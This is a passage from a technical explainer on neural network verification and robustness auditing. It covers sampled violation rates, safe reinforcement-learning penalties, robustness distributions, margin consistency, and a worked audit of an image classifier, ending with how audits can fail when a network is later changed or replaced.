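Y₁ − m* ≤ (Y₂ − Y₁) / ((1 − p)^(−1/a) − 1)

For the small network on [−1, 1.3], a is 1. If the two lowest margins are 0.101 and 0.102, then with 99% confidence m* is at least 0.101 − 0.099 = 0.002. The true value is 0.1, so the limit is loose, but it is above zero.

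The formula printed in the thesis has −a as the exponent instead of −1/a, which appears to be a mistake. The two versions agree when a = 1. When a = 5, as at a smooth minimum with ten inputs, the printed version multiplies the gap by 19 at 99% confidence, while the version above multiplies it by 497. The printed version can therefore make the network look safer than it is.

In α,β-CROWN, Marzari replaces each neuron's proven range with these corrected sample minimums and maximums. The sampled ranges are narrower, so the verifier needs fewer splits. On an image benchmark with 72 properties, the number verified rose from 69 to 71 and the total time fell from 1,554 to 409 seconds. On another with 24 properties, the number rose from 15 to 21. But the "verified" verdicts are no longer proofs. The stated 99% confidence assumes independent, uniform samples and relies on the printed formula. Marzari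 acknowledges that there is no formula for how many samples this method needs.

### Violation rates as a training cost

In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation, guided by a reward. Developers often discourage dangerous actions by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward after an accident, but the network may need many accidents to learn this way. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) subtract an estimated violation rate instead.

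A simulated wheeled robot learned to reach a goal without a map. One property forbids driving forward when an obstacle is close in front, whatever the other sensors read and wherever the goal is. When the robot gets into such a situation, the training program samples random inputs from the region the property covers and uses the share for which the network would drive forward as the penalty. If that share falls from 80% to 40%, the penalty halves, whereas a verifier would return "violated" both times.

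Estimating the violation rate from sampled inputs is fast enough to use during training. On average, across three properties and ten partly trained networks, a formal verification tool computed a violation rate of 76.5% in 157 seconds, while a sample of 100 inputs gave 76.0% in about 0.05 seconds.

Robots trained with the violation rate reached more goals in a new test environment than those trained with a fixed collision cost (7.7 on average against 6.4) and had a lower collision cost (17.9 against 25.5). Robots trained without any penalty reached 10.0 goals, but their collision cost was 52.0. Marchesini and colleagues also used formal verification to measure the trained networks' violation rates. Summed over the three properties, the rates for networks trained with the violation rate were 8% lower than for those trained with the fixed cost when obstacles stood still and 30% lower when they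 moved.

The method depends on developers writing suitable properties. If the robot has an accident that no property covers, the training program adds a property for a small region around that situation, but the new property forbids only the action the robot took. The penalty also doesn't guarantee that the trained network is safe.

### Attackers and assumed distributions

The main objection to violation rates is that an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. Suppose a network has ten inputs, each between 0 and 1, and fails only in a cube with sides of 0.02. The violation rate is about 10⁻¹⁷, so a tester trying a billion random inputs per second would need about three years on average to find a failure. An attacker who can follow the slope of the margin might find one in seconds and then reuse it.

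The rate also depends on an assumed distribution. Marzari and colleagues interpret it as the probability of violating the property, but this is correct only if inputs in use are spread evenly over the region. Real aircraft encounters are not spread evenly, so the 2.20% rate for network 5,8 is not the chance of a bad advisory in flight. Branch and bound can use a more realistic distribution if someone supplies one, but the relevance of the proven bounds then depends on how well that distribution matches real use.

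These objections matter less when the disturbances are random and their distribution is known, as with well-measured sensor noise. The acceptable violation rate then depends on how often the system uses the network. At a rate of 0.1%, a system that makes 10,000 decisions would have about ten failures on average.

Developers can also use failure rates to rank networks that all fail the exact test. A verifier returns "violated" for all three networks in the table, but network 5,8 fails on about 15 times as much of the region as network 4,9. Developers could use this ranking to decide which network to retrain first, but they can't simply replace 5,8 with 4,9 because each ACAS Xu network handles a different situation.

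## How are margins used to audit a classifier?

Researchers usually summarize a classifier's robustness with a single number, robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation within radius ε. A robust accuracy of 75% means that a quarter of the inputs fail. The rest pass, but some may pass so narrowly that a slightly larger perturbation or a slightly different network would make them fail. A margin audit measures how close the passing inputs are to failing.

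In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) raise three objections to relying on robust accuracy alone. Someone has to choose ε in advance, often without knowing how large a change to expect. Robust accuracy doesn't show how large a change each input tolerates. Two networks with similar robust accuracy can also differ greatly in how much change beyond ε their passing inputs tolerate.

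### Three measures of closeness

An auditor can measure how close a test input x₀ is to failing by

- the output margin F(x₀), at the test input itself
- the minimum margin m*, over every input within ε of x₀
- the distance from x₀ to the nearest failure.

The table gives all three for the small network from the earlier sections, with class 1 required and ε = 0.3.

| Test input x₀ | Output margin F(x₀) | Minimum margin m* | Distance to the nearest failure |
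|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 2.333 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.333 |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.133 |

The output margin takes only one run of the network to compute, but it can be misleading. It is the same at −1 and 1, although 1 is seven times closer to a failure. At 1.2 it is positive, although the network fails within the radius. The minimum margin shows whether the property holds at this ε, but gives little information about other radii. The distance to the nearest failure shows whether the property holds at every radius, but usually takes the most computation of the three.

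The slope bound M from the first section connects the last two. If m* is positive, the margin is still at least m* at distance ε from x₀, and falling to zero takes a further distance of at least m*/M. So

distance to the nearest failure ≥ ε + m*/M

For x₀ = 1 this gives 0.3 + 0.1/3 = 0.333, the exact distance. For x₀ = −1 it gives only 0.633.

### Robustness distributions

The largest safe radius of an input is the largest ε at which the network provably keeps the correct class. Bosman and colleagues call this radius the critical ε and its distribution over a set of inputs a robustness distribution. This distribution gives the robust accuracy at every radius ε, which is the fraction of inputs whose largest safe radius is at least ε.

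They measured it for 12 ReLU networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. For each network, they used the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, excluding those the network misclassified, which left 2,301 network-image pairs. They tried radii from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. For 61 pairs (2.6%), they hit a time or memory limit before narrowing the radius down to one step.

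The choice of ε can decide which network looks better. At ε = 0.012, a common choice in earlier work, the network net was robust on 100% of its training images and relu_4_1024 on 93%. At ε = 0.04 the order reversed, with 49% for net and 66% for relu_4_1024. Of all 12 networks, relu_4_1024 had the highest median radius, but it also had a few images with quite small radii. A developer would therefore prefer net if they expect only tiny changes, and relu_4_1024 if they expect larger ones.

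Robustness depended on the network as well as the image. The rank correlation between two networks' radii for the same test images averaged 0.39, and was only 0.13 for net and relu_4_1024. A list of one network's brittle images is therefore a poor guide to another's.

For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test found no significant departure from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the radius follows a bell curve. It also found no significant differences between training and test images. Bosman and colleagues suggest that auditors could use a log-normal distribution to estimate robustness on new inputs without verifying each one. But with about 100 images per network, the test could easily miss a departure among the smallest radii, which matter most in an audit.

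The method worked less well on networks that were harder to verify. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images that an attack has altered, increased the radii in most cases but made them harder to determine. On the digit network with the lowest median radius, the share of test images with an unresolved query near the boundary rose from 5% to 31% or 35%, depending on the training method. On one CIFAR-10 network, no query finished for 30% of the images, or for 62% after one kind of adversarial training. On an adversarially trained traffic-sign network, the average gap between the largest radius proved safe and the smallest known to fail was 0.029, more than seven times the spacing of the radii tested. Plotting only the proved radii could make such a network look less robust than it is, while also plotting the smallest radii known to fail shows how much is unknown.

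### Searching for the largest safe radius

A verifier determines whether a given radius is safe, one radius at a time, so finding the largest safe radius takes a search. For the small network at x₀ = 1, suppose the search starts with the range from 0 to 0.8. The verifier finds a failure at radius 0.4, proves safety at 0.2 and 0.3, and finds another failure at 0.35. The largest safe radius is therefore between 0.3 and 0.35, and continuing to halve the range brings both ends closer to 1/3.

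Some queries take far longer than others, so Bosman and colleagues ran several at once. The result at one radius can make other queries unnecessary, because a network that is safe at that radius is also safe at smaller ones, and a network that fails there also fails at larger ones. Running two queries at a time cut the average waiting time per image from 9,781 to 6,717 seconds but raised processor time from 10,162 to 12,750 seconds. Running eight at a time cut the wait to 4,433 seconds but raised processor time to 27,234 seconds.

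Each of these queries starts from scratch, although they all concern the same network and image. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis et al., 2026) describes a verifier that reuses some of the work from earlier queries. When it proves that a combination of ReLU states can't produce a failure, it records that combination as a conflict. A conflict found at one radius may not hold at a larger one, but it holds at every smaller radius because the smaller region lies inside the larger one.

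In the example, the verifier can prove at radius 0.4 that no failure occurs while h₁ is off, since the margin is then 1. It can therefore skip that case at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35. At radius 0.2 it can also prove that no failure occurs while h₁ is on, because x reaches only 1.2. Reusing that second result at 0.35 would lead it to wrongly declare the network safe. Since a binary search can raise the radius as well as lower it, the verifier has to check that a result came from a larger radius before reusing it.

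Reusing conflicts cut the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds on 1,000 MNIST test images, with a target precision of 0.001. The verifier determined the radius within the time limit for 185 images, up from 160. This is a useful gain, but more than four fifths of the images still had no radius of the required precision.

### Margin consistency

If the output margin ranked inputs in the same order as their distance to the nearest failure, an auditor could find the most fragile ones without any search. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a network with this property margin-consistent. For any two inputs, the one with the smaller output margin must also be the one closer to a change of class. (They measure the margin for the class the network predicts, whether or not it is correct.)

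They prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every ε, some margin threshold separates the brittle inputs, which can change class within ε, from the robust ones. Without margin consistency, the margins order some pair of inputs differently from their distances to the decision boundary, and no threshold can separate that pair when ε lies between the two distances. The small network is not margin-consistent. At ε = 1, the input 1 is brittle and −1 is robust, but both have a margin of 1, so any threshold that flags 1 also flags −1.

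Real networks can be partly consistent, and Kendall's rank correlation τ measures how consistent they are. It is the share of input pairs that have the same order under both measures, minus the share that have opposite orders. If there are no ties, a τ of 1 means that all pairs agree, and a τ of 0.75 means that 87.5% do.

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 32 adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. For 30 of them, τ was between 0.68 and 0.85. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the images that were brittle at ε = 8/255, the test also flagged between 12% and 33% of the robust images.

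As an invented example, suppose that 4,000 of 10,000 images are brittle, and that the test flags 95% of the brittle images and 20% of the robust ones. It then catches 3,800 brittle images, misses 200 and raises 1,200 false alarms. Of the 5,000 images it doesn't flag, 4% are brittle. The test is accurate enough to help decide which images to examine first, but it doesn't prove that the unflagged images are safe.

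On the other two networks, τ was 0.28 and 0.43, and catching 95% of the brittle images meant also flagging about 83% of the robust ones. One of these networks had a robust accuracy of 63.9%, among the highest in the study, so a network can be robust without being margin-consistent. Both were trained with methods designed to increase the distance to the boundary directly, but the experiments don't establish whether that is why they weren't margin-consistent.

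For these two networks, the researchers used 5,000 images with known distance estimates to train a small additional network that predicts the distance using the classifier's internal features. This raised τ to 0.57 and 0.62. The share of robust images flagged fell to 51% for one network and 33% for the other.

The study measured all distances with an attack, so it may have counted some brittle images as robust. It also didn't test whether the correlation holds for inputs designed to defeat the threshold.

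### Later work on margin thresholds

A margin threshold can be proven to catch all successful attacks up to a given size if the difference between any two class scores is known to change by at most M per unit of input distance. Suppose an attacker moves an input by at most ε and changes the network's answer. The new answer did not lead at the original input, so it can lead by at most M·ε at the altered one. A system that rejects every input with a margin of M·ε or less will therefore reject every successful attack of size ε or less.

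For the small network with ε = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3, so the system rejects every input between x ≈ 1.233 and x ≈ 1.433, including unaltered ones. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for image classifiers. The provable M of an ordinary network is too large to be useful, so the method estimates M near each input. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, the detectors rejected every successful attack tested within the permitted distance, but the guarantee covered only 62% to 82% of those attacks.

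The drawback was a high rate of false alarms. At a larger permitted distance, one detector rejected 93.6% of unaltered images. Adversarial training of the classifier reduced this to 32.2%, presumably because it gave unaltered images larger margins.

One could also look for fragile decisions by altering each image slightly and checking whether the prediction flips. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports 84 runs of this test with two kinds of image classifier. The predictions that flipped were mostly those with small margins. Using the test together with the margin was barely better than using the margin alone for identifying which unaltered images the network had misclassified.

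Some methods score a whole network instead. *RDI* (2025) computes a robustness score from distances between the network's internal features, in about a thirtieth of the time a standard attack-based evaluation takes. Such a score may help compare networks, but an auditor can't use it to find the inputs that need attention.

### The steps of an audit

These measures can be combined into an audit of five steps.

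1. **Fix the property.** Choose the test inputs, the radius ε, the treatment of ties and the near-violation threshold δ before seeing any results. Decide whether inputs that the network already misclassifies count as failures.
2. **Normalise the scores.** Divide every margin by a typical value for that network, such as its median output margin on a separate set of inputs. Multiplying all the scores by ten then changes nothing.
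3. **Bound the minimum margin.** For each input, run an attack to get an upper bound U on m* and a proof method to get a lower bound L.
4. **Plot the results.** For each threshold t, plot the share of inputs with U ≤ t and the share with L ≤ t.
5. **Settle the undecided inputs.** Send those with L ≤ 0 < U to a complete verifier, then update the plot.

Step 2 matters even for networks trained on the same data. Ngnawé and colleagues needed a threshold of 1.42 to catch 95% of brittle images on one network and 11.04 on another. They also tried dividing each lead by the distance between the two classes' weights in the last layer, which barely changed how well the threshold worked. This division cancels any scaling of the last layer, but not scaling of earlier layers.

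The true curve lies between the two curves in step 4. The first counts only inputs whose margin is certainly at or below t, because U ≤ t implies m* ≤ t. The second counts every input whose margin could be at or below t, because m* ≤ t implies L ≤ t. At t = 0, this is the usual way to bound robust accuracy from both sides. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) explains that robust accuracy is at most the share of inputs on which the attack fails and at least the share proved robust.

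Step 5 may leave some inputs undecided. *FocusBranch* (2026) reports that its verifier for attacks that change only a few pixels verified 2,799 of 3,189 instances within its time limits. The share verified fell from 99.8% when three pixels could change to 86.6% when five could. An audit should report undecided inputs instead of leaving them out, because the inputs that are hardest to verify may also be closest to failing.

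### A worked audit

Suppose an auditor tests a network on 1,000 images with ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.1, and counts misclassified images as failures. The numbers in this example are invented. The median output margin on a separate set of images is 8, so the auditor divides every margin by 8. A δ of 0.1 therefore corresponds to 0.8 in the original scores.

The attack finds a failure for 180 images and the proof method verifies 700, which leaves 120 undecided. A complete verifier then proves the property for 55 of these, finds a counterexample for 35 and runs out of time on 30. The final count is 755 verified, 215 violated and 30 undecided.

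| Threshold t | Images with m* ≤ t, at least (U ≤ t) | Images with m* ≤ t, at most (L ≤ t) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 130 | 205 |
| 0 | 215 | 245 |
| 0.05 | 255 | 345 |
| 0.1 | 305 | 450 |
| 0.2 | 430 | 590 |
| 0.5 | 720 | 860 |

The row for t = 0 gives the robust accuracy on these images, which is between 75.5% and 78.5%. The row for t = −0.1 shows that at least 130 of the 215 failures have margins below −0.1, so they would still count as failures under a small tolerance.

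In the row for t = 0.1, at most 450 images have a minimum margin of 0.1 or less, so the other 550 provably stay above 0.1. All 550 are verified, which leaves 205 of the 755 verified images that may have a margin of 0.1 or less. Suppose that the 305 images with U ≤ 0.1 consist of the 215 known failures, 5 undecided images and 85 verified ones. Those 85 are near-violations, and the attack has found an input that demonstrates each one. For the other 120 verified images, 0.1 lies between the two bounds, so they may or may not be near-violations. Therefore between 11% (85 of 755) and 27% (205 of 755) of the verified images pass by no more than δ.

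A second network could also have 755 verified images, 740 of them with margins that provably stay above 0.1. Its robust accuracy would be the same, but at most 2% of its passing images would be near-violations.

The auditor can narrow the range for the first network by using the complete verifier to check whether F(x) > 0.1 holds for the 120 unclear images. The earlier proofs that F(x) > 0 don't show by how much the property holds.

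The table doesn't show whether an image that passes would also pass at a larger radius. An image with m* = 0.05 may fail at ε = 0.021, or its margin may level off and never reach zero. To find out, the auditor would need to search for the image's largest safe radius or use a bound on how fast the margin falls as the radius grows. The audit also doesn't show how often the network will fail in use.

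### Weak attacks

An auditor who relied on the attack alone would have reported 820 robust images, including at least 35 that fail. With a weaker attack that found only 100 failures, the auditor would have reported 900 robust images.

In the full audit, the 80 failures that the weaker attack missed would be among the undecided images sent to the complete verifier. The audit would still miss some near-violations because U would be too high.

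### Test sets that miss the worst cases

If the 1,000 images in the worked audit are a random sample of those the network will be used on, its robust accuracy on all such images is between about 73% and 81%, with 95% confidence. If the auditor picked clear, well-lit images, the result may not apply to other images.

Even a representative sample can miss the weakest points. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, argue that ordinary robust accuracy says nothing about which samples are easiest to attack, and they construct such samples deliberately. They choose training images for which an estimate of the minimum margin is lowest:

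estimated m* = F(x₀) − ε · (sum of the absolute slopes of F at x₀)

For the small network at x₀ = 1.2 with ε = 0.3, the estimate is 0.4 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.5, which equals the true minimum. At x₀ = 0.9 the estimate is 1, because the slope there is zero, but the true minimum is 0.4. The estimate can therefore miss a drop in the margin that starts a short distance from x₀.

Jung and Szyller then relabel each chosen image, which they call a canary, with its strongest wrong class and retrain the network. If the network learns the wrong label, they use an attack to try to restore the original one. On one CIFAR-10 network with 1% canaries, the attack succeeded on 91.1% of learned canaries, compared with 36.8% of ordinary, correctly classified images. With randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, the average certified radius was 0.449 for ordinary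 images and 0.061 for canaries.

These differences are hard to interpret as hidden flaws in a finished network. A canary still looks like its original class, so we would expect a small change to be able to restore the original answer. The auditor must also retrain the network, so the test examines a training method rather than the network a company plans to release. The test did reveal differences between methods, though. Two defences with attack success rates of 37% and 39% on ordinary images had rates of 91% and 64% on canaries.

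Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, tested whether networks that are more robust on one set of images are also more robust on another. They trained ten networks on each of two datasets and verified each network on 100 images, split into two halves. On MNIST, the correlation between the networks' results on the two halves was at least 0.966. On photographs of the surface of Mars, where the task was to detect frost, it was as low as 0.311. The low correlation may be partly due to chance, since each half had only 50 images. Still, an auditor who chose the most robust frost network on one half could not count on it being the most robust on the other.

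### Changes made after the audit

A proof applies only to the network that the verifier analysed. If the developer changes the weights later, the auditor can use the margins to work out which results still hold. *FragileFlow* (2026) proves that a change of at most e in every score lowers the margin by at most 2e, as with the rounding errors discussed earlier. Suppose an update to the network in the worked audit changes no normalised score by more than 0.05 anywhere in the tested regions. The 550 images with minimum margins above 0.1 then remain robust, and the auditor has to recheck only the others. The 0.05 limit must be established for the whole of each region, because the scores may change more elsewhere in the region than at the test image.

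Retraining usually changes far more. The ten networks that Le and Cao trained on MNIST differed only in their random seeds, which determine details such as the starting weights. Their accuracies were almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At ε = 0.007, the verifier proved robustness for 54.3% of the images on average, but the standard deviation was 28.9 points. Some of this variation may reflect how easy each network was to verify within the five-minute limit. Either way, a developer who retrains a network with the same data and code can't assume that the old audit still applies, even if the accuracy is unchanged.

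A company could also change its network deliberately once the auditor has left. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much damage this could do. Their property is demographic parity, which requires two groups of people to receive favourable decisions at the same rate. An auditor checks the decisions for at most B people, and the company may afterwards change any decision outside that set. Let N be the number of decisions that the company could reverse to widen the gap between the groups, and let s be the size of the larger group. However the auditor chooses the B people, the company can widen the gap by at least

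(N − B) / s

or by zero if B is larger than N.

Suppose the network accepts 300 of 500 applicants from one group and 250 of 500 from another, so the acceptance rates are 60% and 50%. The company can widen the gap by accepting the 200 rejected applicants in the first group and rejecting the 250 accepted applicants in the second, so N = 450. If the auditor checks 100 applicants, the company can still widen the gap by at least (450 − 100)/500, or 70 percentage points, without changing any decision the auditor checked. The gap would then be at least 80 points instead of 10.

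An auditor can use closeness to the decision boundary to choose whom to check. Verma and colleagues tested a method that starts with the people closest to the boundary, using confidence to measure closeness in neural networks. It left the company less room to change unaudited decisions than random selection did, especially with neural networks. This is probably because small changes to a network reverse close decisions first. But the formula assumes the company can reverse any unaudited decision, however large its margin, and under that assumption no ranking can protect those decisions.

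A robustness audit can also fail to detect that the network has been replaced. Each proof covers a whole region around a test image rather than a single decision, but a replacement network could behave well in the 1,000 audited regions and badly elsewhere. The simplest protection is to record a digital fingerprint of the audited weights and compare it with the deployed file's fingerprint.

An audit is harder if the company won't reveal its weights. Song, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, use cryptography to compute a proven lower bound on the margin without showing the weights to the auditor or the test inputs to the company. The calculation took between 0.1 and 200 seconds, depending on the network and the connection. They warn that accumulated numerical errors could reverse the sign of a bound close to zero. Their method also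 assumes that both sides follow the protocol. It would not stop a company from submitting one network for the audit and deploying another.
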